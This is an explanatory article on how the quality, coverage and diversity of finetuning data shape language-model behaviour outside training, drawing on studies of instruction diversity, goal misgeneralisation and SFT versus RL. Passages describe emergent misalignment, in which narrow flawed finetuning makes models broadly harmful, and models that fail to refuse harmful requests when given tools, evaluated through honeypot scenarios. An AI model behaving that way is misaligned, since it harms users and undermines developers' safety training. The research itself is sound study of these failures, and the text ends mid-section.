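# How the quality and coverage of finetuning data affect what language models do outside their training distribution

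## What quality, coverage and out-of-distribution mean for finetuning data

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities. Finetuning is further training on a smaller, selected dataset after the model has learned from a very large body of text. Developers finetune to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines to help with crimes.

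The finetuning dataset is always small compared with the range of situations in which people later use the model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concede that nobody can list and train on every scenario in which a model might misbehave. In the remaining situations, the model's behaviour depends on generalisation, meaning how training on some cases changes behaviour in others. Developers can influence generalisation through the answers they put in the dataset and the situations they choose to include.

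### What a training example looks like at each stage

Suppose a developer wants an assistant that refuses harmful requests, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's email account.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, each example is a passage from a web page, a book or a program, and the model predicts the next token at each position. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to make the actual next token more probable. One passage might be a news report about an email break-in, another a forum post that explains how to do it, and a third a chapter of a novel in which a computer system carries one out. The model is trained to predict all three in the same way. The resulting base model can continue any of them but has no settled habit of refusing anything.

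Some developers follow this with document training, which they call synthetic document finetuning or midtraining. The texts read like ordinary documents but are written for training. One might be a magazine article describing how and why the assistant turns down requests for break-ins. Kutasov and colleagues first train a base model on such documents, written by other language models, and then train it on chats.

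Supervised finetuning (SFT) uses pairs of a prompt and an answer. The prompt holds the user's message and any earlier turns. It may also hold a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the assistant) and descriptions of tools, meaning functions such as a web search or a command line that the model can call. In the invented case the user asks how to get into the neighbour's account, and the answer declines and gives a reason. Training minimises this loss:

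L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the given answer and θ is the model's parameters. A token the model already gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one it gave probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the largest corrections come from tokens the model was unlikely to write. The sum includes only the answer's tokens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) masks the system prompt, the user's message and all earlier turns from the loss, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise takes no loss on the user's turns. The model therefore learns to reproduce only the answers, with the prompts as context.

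A person or a model can write the answers in finetuning data. TDWI's trade explainer *Constitutional AI* (2026) describes one method in which a model drafts a response, criticises the draft against written principles and revises it. The revised version becomes the training answer.

In reinforcement learning (RL), an example consists of a prompt and a way of scoring the model's response, with no answer given. In the method that TDWI describes, the model generates two responses to the same prompt and a separate model picks the better one. If one response explains the break-in and the other declines, the update makes responses like the second more probable. Someone still has to choose the prompts for RL.

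The same source material can be used in several stages of training. Anthropic's post *Claude's new constitution* describes a document that sets out the character the company intends for its models. According to the post, Claude itself uses the document to produce training data: material for learning the document, conversations to which it might apply, and responses that follow it.

### Quality, coverage and diversity

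Response quality is the degree to which the answers in the dataset are correct, well reasoned and in keeping with the intended character. Coverage is which important situations appear in the dataset, and how often. Diversity is how much the examples differ along a stated dimension, such as topic, task or format.

Suppose the developer collects 50,000 requests for help with email break-ins and pairs each with a careful refusal. The dataset is large and its answers are good, but it covers only one topic. A colleague gathers 5,000 prompts on fraud, stalking, weapons and drugs in a dozen languages, and has the answers written in a hurry. Some answers give a false reason for refusing, and others refuse but then supply the instructions. This dataset is varied, but its answers are poor. A third dataset has only 600 prompts, but they cover the same topics and languages as the colleague's, and somebody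 has checked every answer, so it is both good and varied. For topics beyond email, ranking the three datasets by size would put them in the reverse order of their usefulness.

Diversity depends only on the dataset, whereas coverage also depends on the situations in which the model will be used. A set of refusals on 200 topics in 30 languages is very diverse in topic and language, but if no example includes a command line, the set doesn't cover situations where the assistant has access to one.

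Developers can change the prompts and the answers independently. In some experiments, Kutasov and colleagues had the model write more reflective answers to the same kind of scenario. In others, they kept the user's request fixed and added tool definitions and more varied system prompts.

Training examples can vary in ways that affect the correct decision and in ways that do not. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with a laboratory that trained a neural network to recognise forks. The number of tines matters to whether an object is a fork, but the lighting does not. More variety in tines shows the network where the category ends, while more variety in lighting teaches it to ignore lighting. For an assistant, the kind of decision it faces would be relevant, while the prompt's length or incidental details would be irrelevant. The essay recommends more variety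 of both kinds, but it argues by analogy, and its author acknowledges that little work so far has tested the idea directly on alignment.

### Out of distribution: in what respect, and relative to which stage

A test prompt is in distribution if it comes from the same kind of cases as the finetuning data, and out of distribution (OOD) if it differs from them. The word tells a reader little until somebody says in what respect it differs. The invented refusal dataset has at least five edges:

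| Dimension | What the dataset contains | A prompt outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Email break-ins and fraud | A request about growing a pathogen |
| Task | The user asks for advice | The user asks for a translation of a harmful manual |
| Format | A plain question in prose | The same question inside a comment in a program |
| Setting | A chat without tools | The assistant can send email and run commands |
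| Difficulty | An openly harmful request | A request whose purpose emerges only over six innocent-looking steps |

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test generalisation in language processing, describes distribution shifts using p(x), the distribution of inputs, and p(y|x), the distribution of correct outputs given an input. Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but the correct answer to each input stays the same. Under label shift, p(x) stays the same but the correct answers change. Under full shift, both change. The paper's example of label shift is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. Adding a note naming the product turns the problem back into covariate shift.

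The same difficulty can arise with refusal data. The right response to a request for exploit code may depend on whether it comes from an anonymous member of the public or from someone at a firm that tests its own systems. If the prompt doesn't include that context, there is no fact about what good generalisation would be. Good generalisation is clearer when the assistant is given tools, because a harmful request is still harmful when the assistant can carry it out itself.

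How far an input lies outside the training data matters, as well as in which direction. In the fork example, a network that has seen forks with three and five tines should handle one with four. Forks with two or six tines are just outside the training range for number of tines, while a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is far outside the training data on several dimensions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measures a similar distance in language models and finds that the farther a prompt's internal representation is from the finetuning data, the less finetuning changes the response.

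Whether a prompt is out of distribution also depends on which training stage it is compared with. A prompt that gives the assistant a command line is new relative to the refusal dataset but not relative to pretraining text, which is full of command-line logs, automation scripts and stories about machines that act on their own. The 2022 review treats the stages between which a shift occurs as something to specify separately. It also warns that researchers often cannot inspect the pretraining data of large models, so they assume a shift they have not verified. Finetuning studies mostly avoid this problem by defining the shift relative to the finetuning set. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) calls a domain OOD if the SFT dataset does not represent it. Domingues and colleagues sort their test items into 15 subject categories and drop any item whose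 category matches the finetuning data, so a model finetuned on insecure code is not tested on requests for malware.

### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose the invented dataset covers only one setting, chats without tools, and the assistant refuses a harmful request in every example. The rules "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in chats without tools" then give the same answer to every training prompt, so they have the same loss. A model following either rule would also pass a test on a held-out tenth of the examples, since those are chats without tools too. Ten times as many examples of the same kind would not distinguish the rules. Only a test with tools would do so. For example, the developer could give the assistant an email tool, ask it to send the neighbour a fake password-reset message, and see whether it refuses.

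The rule "refuse everything" also fits the data. Coverage works by eliminating rules that would otherwise fit, and a modest number of harmless requests with helpful answers would eliminate this one.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) defined this situation in general terms in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They trained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, varying only choices that ought not to matter, such as the random seed. Scores on held-out data were similar across runs, but scores on stress tests, which probe a specific kind of behaviour, varied. If the training data had determined the rule the models learned, all the runs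 should have failed in the same way. The models were mostly classifiers and risk predictors that predate chat assistants, so the study is better evidence for the concept and the method than for the size of the problem in a finetuned assistant.

D'Amour and colleagues separate this from cases in which the data favour the wrong rule. In one such case, a system for diagnosing skin cancer learned to rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions, because the marks predicted the diagnosis in the training images. The equivalent here would be a dataset that includes chats with tools in which the assistant goes along with harmful requests, so that the narrow rule fits the data better than the intended one. To fix this, the developer has to correct or remove the faulty answers, whereas fixing a missing setting requires new prompts.

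A contrastive test, one of the stress tests in the 2020 study, changes one feature of an input and keeps everything else the same. In the example, the tester would pose each harmful request twice, once with tool definitions and once without.

Kutasov and colleagues, who encountered the missing-tools gap in a real Claude model, hypothesise that where safety training gives too little coverage, a model tends to fall back on its pretraining prior, the behaviour it learned from pretraining text. On their account, the model treats a test scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as stories about AI usually go. Zhang and colleagues provide a partial check from a different setting, in which they finetuned models on bad advice and other flawed answers. Across 1,414 ordinary user questions, these models' harmlessness scores on each question correlated with those of the pretrained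 model at about 0.3 on average. Some of the pattern seems to be inherited from pretraining, but most of the variation has other sources. The prior can also help. If pretraining has already taught the model to group harmful requests together wherever they occur, the broad rule may be the easier one to learn.

### Wanted and unwanted spread

More generalisation is not always better, because bad behaviour can spread as well as good. Mukherjee and colleagues define a behaviour as spreading when finetuning on one domain makes it appear in another. This definition covers both careful refusals and dangerous medical advice, and they point out that otherwise good datasets can contain bad behaviour that nobody intended. The extreme case is emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on flawed answers of one narrow kind produces broadly harmful behaviour.

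Suppose the person who wrote the refusals often accused users of being criminals. The developer wants the assistant to refuse harmful requests in settings with tools too, but not to copy the accusations in any setting. It should also still help with harmless requests, such as a user asking to reset their own password. Good OOD generalisation means that only the wanted behaviour spreads. Counting refusals with tools is not enough to test for this, because an assistant that refused every request and insulted every user would get a perfect score.

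### How a judge model scores responses

Free-text responses have no answer key, so researchers usually have a second language model, the judge, grade them. The prompts may be everyday questions or honeypot evaluations, which are fictional scenarios that give the model being tested a tempting opportunity to misbehave. Because that model draws its tokens at random, the same prompt can produce a good response once and a bad one the next time, so researchers sample several responses per prompt. Domingues and colleagues sample 10, and Zhang and colleagues sample 50 or 100.

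The judge then gives each response two scores from 0 to 100. In the version that Domingues and colleagues use, a behaviour score of 100 means fully aligned and 0 means the strongest form of the bad behaviour. The coherence score runs from nonsense at 0, through confused or rambling at 50, to clear at 100. They do not take a single number from the judge but average over the numbers it might have given, weighted by their probabilities: a judge that puts 60% on a score of 20 and 40% on a score of 40 yields 28. Following the study that first described emergent misalignment, they count a response as coherent above 50 and as misaligned below 30. The misalignment rate is then

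(coherent responses with a behaviour score below 30) ÷ (all coherent responses).

Sampling the invented assistant 10 times on each of 100 harmful requests with tools gives 1,000 responses. If 50 are incoherent and 190 of the other 950 score below 30, the rate is 20%. The assistant could be misbehaving every time on a fifth of the requests, or a fifth of the time on every request. As a real example, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) sampled eight responses to each of 168 out-of-domain prompts from a model finetuned on medical data, and counted 360 of the 1,344 responses as misaligned, or 26.8%.

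Coherence is scored separately because finetuning can damage a model's general ability, and a garbled answer is not evidence of bad intent. Mukherjee and colleagues use a simpler method, in which a judge classifies each response as showing the trait, not showing it, or degenerate. They discard any evaluation in which a quarter or more of the responses are degenerate. Evaluators also have to decide how to count refusals. Domingues and colleagues count a refusal as aligned when the prompt invites dangerous content, but exclude it when the question has a factual answer, because a refusal gives the judge nothing to check.

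Researchers dispute how valid such scores are, because the rate depends on the choice of judge and threshold. Even a reliable rate would not show that finetuning caused the behaviour. To test that, Domingues and colleagues run the same prompts on the model before finetuning, and for nearly all their datasets they also train a control on identical prompts with good answers. If the invented assistant refused 70% of harmful requests with tools before its refusal training and refuses 72% afterwards, the dataset has barely changed how it responds to those requests, however well it now behaves in chat.

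## What theory and artificial tasks say about coverage

Long before chat assistants existed, learning theorists studied coverage in a simpler problem, where a program learns to answer a yes-or-no question on one kind of data and then has to answer it on another. A spam filter, for instance, may learn from current users' email and then sort a new user's. Theorems about this problem state exactly what training data can guarantee. Artificial tasks, in which the experimenter controls every example, show what small networks do in practice.

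### An upper limit on error in a new domain

The classical result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the domain that supplies the training data the source, S, and the domain where people use the classifier the target, T. For any rule h in the set H of rules that the learner can represent, they prove that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

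The full theorem adds a term for estimating the distance from a finite sample, which shrinks as the sample grows.

The left side is the share of target cases that h gets wrong, and ε_S(h) is the same share on the source. The middle term, ½ d, measures how far apart the two domains are. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. Finding it takes inputs but no correct answers. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in H achieves. When λ is large, no rule in H works well on both domains, and source data alone cannot lead to a good target rule.

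The invented refusal assistant makes a yes-or-no decision of this kind: refuse or help. Its dataset contains only chats without tools. Suppose it errs on 2% of those, and the target is chats with tools. Here λ is near zero, since "refuse harmful requests" is right in both settings. But a language model can represent one rule that refuses everything when tools are present and another that refuses nothing when tools are present, with identical behaviour elsewhere. These two rules agree on every source chat and disagree on every target chat, so ½ d is 1. The theorem's upper bound on the target error is therefore about 102%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

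Ordinary training lowers the first term. Answer quality affects λ. Suppose a tenth of the answers in a dataset are wrong, and the same requests make up a tenth of the target domain. Every rule is then wrong about each of those requests in one domain or the other, so λ is at least 0.1 however long the training runs.

*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on adapting robot-control models, points out that training cannot move two fixed domains closer together. The developer can only change the training data, for example by adding chats with tools. Ben-David and colleagues cover this case in a second theorem, where the learner minimises a weighted error, with weight α on target examples and 1 − α on source examples. The distance and λ are then multiplied by 2(1 − α), so they drop out as α approaches 1, leaving the error from having a limited number of target examples. With values close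 to those of their own data, a linear classifier gains nothing from source data once it has about 3,130 target examples, even if source data is unlimited.

### Why the bound cannot forecast a language model's behaviour

Ben-David and colleagues tested an approximation of their bound on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target and other products as sources. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above ½, the error rate of a coin toss. They say the values are not meant as numerical estimates of the true error. The approximation was still somewhat useful because more distant sources led to higher error on clothing reviews, and the weighting that minimised the bound also gave low error in practice.

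Error bounds are looser for neural networks. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, computed existing bounds for image classifiers and found that all were vacuous, meaning that they allow any error rate. Much of the looseness came from the terms that account for finite samples. A newer type of analysis gave considerably tighter bounds.

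Applying the bound to a finetuned assistant raises further difficulties. The assistant writes free text, so a single yes-or-no error does not describe its behaviour. Estimating λ requires correct answers from the target, which the developer lacks. The distance term is a worst case over all pairs of rules in H, including absurd ones that no training run would produce. Pretraining makes some rules much easier to reach than others, and the bound does not account for this.

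Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) show in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that the worst case can be very misleading. In their example, a network learns to tell cats from dogs on photos whose top-left pixel is always red. The rules "cat or dog" and "cat or dog, with the answers swapped if that pixel is yellow" both fit the data. Because the two rules disagree on every yellow-pixel photo, the worst-case distance between red-pixel and yellow-pixel photos is as large as it can be, yet nobody expects a practical system to fail on the yellow ones.

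Their alternative assumes that inputs divide into distinct features and that the learner prefers rules that use few of them. With enough examples, any such rule that fits the training data also works on the test data, provided the two distributions match on the features used by the true rule and on those used by the learned rule. Other features may differ without limit. The condition on the learned rule matters for dataset design because the rule can use a feature that never varies in training without causing errors there, then fail when that feature changes, even if the feature has nothing to do with the right answer. In the refusal dataset, the absence of tools is such a feature. The theorem gives a reason to vary it, but whether finetuning a language model favours rules with few features is an empirical question, and there is no ready-made list of a chat's features.

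Another branch of theory concerns the number of training domains rather than the number of examples. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, ask how many randomly chosen domains a learner has to see before it does acceptably on nearly all the unseen ones. They assume that some rule does acceptably on every domain. The required number depends on how the rules and the domains interact. If each rule performs similarly across all the domains, very few are enough, even when the rules are complex. They also warn against average scores: an average error of 25% can mean no errors on three quarters of the domains and 100% error on the rest. Their guarantee requires training domains drawn at random from the family that matters, whereas a developer usually starts with the topics that come to mind.

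### How often a rare case appears

If a kind of case has frequency p and a developer draws n examples independently, the chance of drawing no such case is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for p = 0.1%.

| Examples drawn | Expected number of such cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 99.3% |

Common properties can combine to produce cases with a frequency of 0.1%. If a tenth of conversations involve tools, a tenth are in a language other than English and a tenth reveal a harmful purpose only gradually, then one in a thousand has all three properties, assuming the properties are independent. There are also many such combinations. With 200 separate kinds of case at 0.1% each, a sample of 1,000 conversations misses about 74 of them on average. A sample of 5,000 misses only one or two on average, but still has only about a 26%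 chance of containing all 200.

The formula assumes that examples are drawn independently from the situations in which people will use the model, but finetuning data often come from templates or another language model. If that source never produces a conversation in which the assistant has a command line, p is zero for the dataset and increasing n does not help. At a rate of 0.1%, a random sample would need about 50,000 examples to contain 50 such conversations, so writing 50 on purpose takes much less work.

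A model also won't necessarily learn a behaviour from one example. A single refusal with an email tool is compatible with the rule "refuse harmful requests whatever the tools", with "refuse when the tool is email" and with memorising that one prompt. It also contributes very little to the total loss. Aaronson and colleagues give a related theorem for yes-or-no rules. If every kind of event common enough to matter at test time is at least ρ times as frequent in training as in testing, the number of examples their guarantee requires grows roughly as 1/ρ. The guarantee therefore requires about ten times as much data when cases are a tenth as common in the dataset as in use. The theorem gives no guarantee for cases that never occur in the dataset, however large the dataset is.

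### Many rules or many examples of each

Separating the effect of variety from that of quantity requires varying one while holding the other fixed. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) did this with string rewriting in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*. Each prompt contains a rule and a string, and the model has to replace the first occurrence of one substring with another. For example, the rule "iss becomes art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". The rule is the instruction, so the experimenters could choose the number of instructions and the number of strings per instruction separately.

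The researchers trained small six-layer transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch. Every training set held a million examples. They tested each model on 100,000 examples with instructions it had never seen. Models trained on fewer than 300 instructions never generalised, although they had more than 3,000 examples of each instruction. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a handful of examples of each. The change was sharp and came near 400 instructions, though elsewhere in the paper the researchers put it at about 500.

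In the next experiment, between 10% and 50% of the data consisted of cases in which the rule does not apply and the model should return the string unchanged. Models that had seen only a few instructions copied every string, like the assistant that refuses everything, so they scored perfectly where copying was right and failed on the rest. The number of instructions needed for models to perform real replacements barely changed.

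Variety in how often the substring occurred mattered too, as well as the number of instructions. In one test, the substring could occur between one and 20 times in the string. The table gives accuracy by the number of instructions and how often the substring occurred in the training strings.

| Instructions | Once | 10 times | 15 times | 20 times | Mixed (1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
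| 200 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 41% | 71% | 59% | 28% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 71% | 88% | 84% | 73% | 94% |

Mixing the occurrence counts raised accuracy from almost zero to 62% with 500 instructions, but made no difference with 200. Variety in the counts could partly make up for a shortage of instructions if the shortage was not too severe.

Models trained on many instructions of a single kind also failed to generalise. Zhang and colleagues restricted the training substrings to repeated characters (aaabbbccc), repeated blocks (abcabc) or mirrored blocks, and tested on less regular ones. Accuracy was zero after training on any single kind, and combining the first two kinds did not help. Models generalised only when trained on a mixture of all three, and again only with more than 500 instructions. The invented dataset of 50,000 refusals about email break-ins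 has the same weakness, because it contains many examples of only one kind.

Real datasets are uneven, with a few common tasks and many rare ones. Zhang and colleagues imitated this by distributing the million examples across the instructions according to a power law. Models trained on 10,000 or 100,000 instructions lost little accuracy, but those trained on 1,000 lost accuracy steeply once the distribution became too uneven. *ONLY-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), a longer paper on the same experiments, attributes the drop to instructions that each make up less than 0.1% of the data being barely represented, so that the model in effect trains on fewer than 500 instructions.

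This is good evidence that a rule can be present in the data and still contribute little, but the explanation is incomplete. In a set of a million examples, 0.1% is 1,000, yet models trained on 100,000 evenly spread instructions succeeded with only 10 examples of each, so a fixed minimum per instruction can't explain both results. Perhaps the common instructions crowd out the rare ones, or a model that can do well on a few frequent rules has less to gain from learning a general method.

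### CoinRun and the cost of removing a false cue

In string rewriting, too little variety left the models unable to do the task. Too little variety can also leave a model capable but pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. The researchers used RL to train an agent on 100,000 generated levels. The layouts varied widely, but the coin was always at the right end.

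During training, the coin was always at the wall at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. To test whether the agent was aiming for the wall or just going right, they built levels with an end wall it could pass through. All 114 times it reached the wall, the agent went through and kept going right, so it was not aiming for the wall.

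They then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. With 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000. The other 98,000 still fitted both rules, but an agent that followed "go right" now lost reward on some levels, while one that followed "get the coin" did not.

Such an agent can hit the coin by accident on its way right, so the scoring method matters. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline that chose at random among moves to the right collected it in 55.50%. Without that baseline, 59% could be mistaken for a partial success. Langosco and colleagues made a similar check by measuring how often an agent would run into an invisible coin.

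Partial coverage was enough in the coin game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, though, partial coverage worked less well. The agent had to reach a piece of cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner. As the region grew, the agent did better in fully random mazes, but it kept using the corner as a cue until the region was quite large. The variety needed to stop an agent from relying on a false cue therefore differs even between two simple games, so 2% is not a general rule.

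When the training data fit more than one rule, the network's own tendencies determine which rule it learns. In another maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training favoured colour over shape. A developer who wanted the agent to follow shape would have had to include lines of other colours in training.

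### The same question with pretrained models

All these networks were trained from scratch. A pretrained model can already replace strings, so Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, a harder task: replace a word in a sentence, then encrypt the new word by shifting its letters by a number given in the instruction. After finetuning on 40,000 examples, the model handled only the cases where nothing needed replacing if the data contained few instructions, but learned the whole operation if it contained more. At 9,000 instructions, halving the data hurt generalisation only when it was done unevenly.

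*ONLY-IF* studied coverage with an algebra task. Given a rule such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), the model had to find where it applied in a long expression and rewrite that part. Every run used 50,000 training examples, and the pretrained model Mistral-7B did better on unseen rules when the training set contained more rules and fewer examples of each. When the test instead used more deeply nested versions of rules from the training set, adding unrelated rules helped up to a point and then hurt, because they displaced examples of the tested rules.

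The same peak appeared with real coding data. Zhang and colleagues finetuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a model for writing programs, on 20,000 coding examples and then replaced some of them with general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The score averages results on two coding benchmarks and a stricter version of each.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| 20,000 coding | 64.2 |
| 18,000 coding and 2,000 general | 67.1 |
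| 15,000 coding and 5,000 general | 64.5 |
| 75,000 coding | 66.4 |

The mixed set of 20,000 beat a coding set almost four times its size, but by only 0.7 points. Its gain over the smaller coding set came from one of the two benchmarks, HumanEval, where the score rose from 62.2 to 68.3. On MBPP, the score fell from 75.7 to 75.4.

Their experiment on general-purpose models found a larger headline effect, but there is a clearer reason to be cautious about it. They finetuned Mistral-7B on UltraInteract, a collection of mathematics, coding and logic problems, either alone or mixed with OpenOrca, a broader collection. The model trained on a half-and-half mixture of 20,000 examples averaged 44.9 across their benchmarks, against 41.7 for the model trained on 80,000 examples of UltraInteract alone. Much of that lead comes from a test of following explicit instructions, on which the mixed model scored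 43.9 and the other 24.7. Without that test, the model trained on the larger, narrower set leads by 51.6 to 49.0. Variety helped most on the skill that the narrow data had left out, and size mattered more on the remaining benchmarks. The two datasets also differ in the format and quality of their answers, not only in their topics, so these comparisons do not isolate variety as the string experiments do.

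Because the string experiments held the number of examples fixed, they show that coverage can matter separately from size. Their threshold of about 400 instructions comes from a six-layer network that had to learn replacement from scratch. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial set-up may leave out the effects of knowledge from pretraining. The number of examples needed to teach an assistant to refuse harmful requests when it has tools depends on how much of the right rule it already learned in pretraining, and on whether it also learned a competing rule.

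## Experiments on ordinary skills

If pretraining has already taught a model most of what it needs, a small finetuning set may be enough. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for this in *LIMA*. They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that finetuning mainly teaches it which style and format to answer in. To test this, they finetuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on exactly 1,000 examples.

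### A thousand examples

The set contained 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange forums, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit, 50 examples from a collection of language tasks, and 200 examples that the researchers wrote themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those from the same base model finetuned on 52,000 examples.

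The researchers also looked at 20 prompts unlike any training task, such as a request for a stand-up comedy routine. The model failed on four of them (20%), compared with 12% of a sample of 50 mostly familiar prompts. Twenty prompts are too few to distinguish a small decline from no decline.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the effects of quality, diversity and quantity by training a 7-billion-parameter model on different sets and having ChatGPT grade its answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, filtering for good answers raised the grade by half a point. The filtered set also beat 2,000 wikiHow articles, which have good answers but only "how to" prompts. This comparison does not isolate diversity, because the wikiHow answers in the LIMA set are also more than three times as long as the Stack Exchange answers. Training on up to 16 times as many Stack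 Exchange examples did not improve the grade.

The 1,000 examples included no conversations with several turns, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After the researchers added 30 such conversations and retrained the model, it failed on one of 46. Only 13 of the examples involved harmful requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It did worse when the intent was implicit, as when a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog.

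Later work supports finetuning on small sets but not the idea that quantity is irrelevant. *LIMIT* (2023) confirmed that models trained only on LIMA's examples do well when GPT-4 judges their answers. On standard benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they did worse than models trained on more conventional instruction data. This was because LIMA's examples look less like exam questions, not because there are fewer of them, since training on a random 1,000 examples from a conventional set of 56,200 could match training on the full set. Combining 1,000 examples of each kind improved results on both types of test.

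*From Macro to Micro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared training sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples drawn from a pool of 117,000 prompts. One model rewrote all the answers to keep their quality similar. Larger sets generally gave better models, unlike in LIMA, where performance plateaued, though some small, varied sets beat larger, more uniform ones. The effect of diversity depended on what varied. The table gives the fitted change in score from the least to the most diverse sets, on a scale where 50 means matching a model trained on 10,000 random examples.

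| What varied | 10,000 examples | 20,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of the prompts | +2.4 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| Finer tags for the prompts, such as intent | +4.9 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| Words in the prompts | −5.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Words in the answers | +5.4 | +6.7 | +10.1 |

The same model wrote the training answers and judged these tests, so the scores may partly reflect imitation of its wording. But when Li and colleagues checked its verdicts against GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo reversed only 8% of them.

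Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared repeating training examples with adding new ones in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They finetuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems with long worked solutions. For the same number of training steps, the model scored 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, after eight passes through about 2,500 problems, and 46.8% after one pass through 20,000. Eight passes through all 20,000 raised the score further, to 63.3%, but took eight times the computation.

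### The claim that SFT memorises and RL generalises

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argued in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that the training method matters more than any of this. They finetuned a vision-language Llama model on two tasks whose rules they could change. In General Points, a card game, the model has to combine the values of four cards into a formula that equals 24. The prompt stated that jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left", "right" and similar terms in the test.

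The table gives results under the changed rules: the share of games solved in General Points and the share of correct steps in V-IRL.

| Task | At the start | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Points, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| General Points, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

In the navigation task, SFT failed to teach the new rule and also damaged a skill the model already had. The model could use "left" and "right" well before SFT but almost never did afterward. However, every RL run started from a model that had been through some SFT, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to make its output format stable.

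The training prompts were consistent with both "a king counts as 10" and "a king counts as whatever value is given in the prompt". RL used the same prompts, so this ambiguity cannot by itself explain why SFT and RL differed. But it raises the question of how SFT would perform if trained on prompts that rule out the first reading.

### Instructions that never varied

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this with General Points and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The training set had 3,981 positions from a 6×6 grid with one box, each paired with the correct move (up, down, left or right). In one test, the prompt told the model to write these moves as 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively.

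After ordinary SFT, the model's success on this version fell to zero. Early in training it mostly answered with the permitted numbers, but it soon stopped doing so. Lin and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to ignore any part of the prompt that never changed, an explanation they call the frozen-prompt hypothesis.

To check this, they built "fake environments", in which the prompt specifies numbers but the scoring accepts only the old words. A model that ignored the new instruction and solved the puzzle as before would succeed, but one that had lost the ability to solve it would still fail. Qwen2.5-7B, another Alibaba model, scored 93% in the fake Sokoban, close to its 98% on the original version.

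They then varied the instructions. In each Sokoban training example, they replaced the four directions with four random words and stated in the prompt what each word meant. In General Points, they changed the value of the face cards from example to example. In separate runs, they kept the prompts fixed but replaced the bare answers with worked reasoning that leads to the answer. The first table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B in Sokoban.

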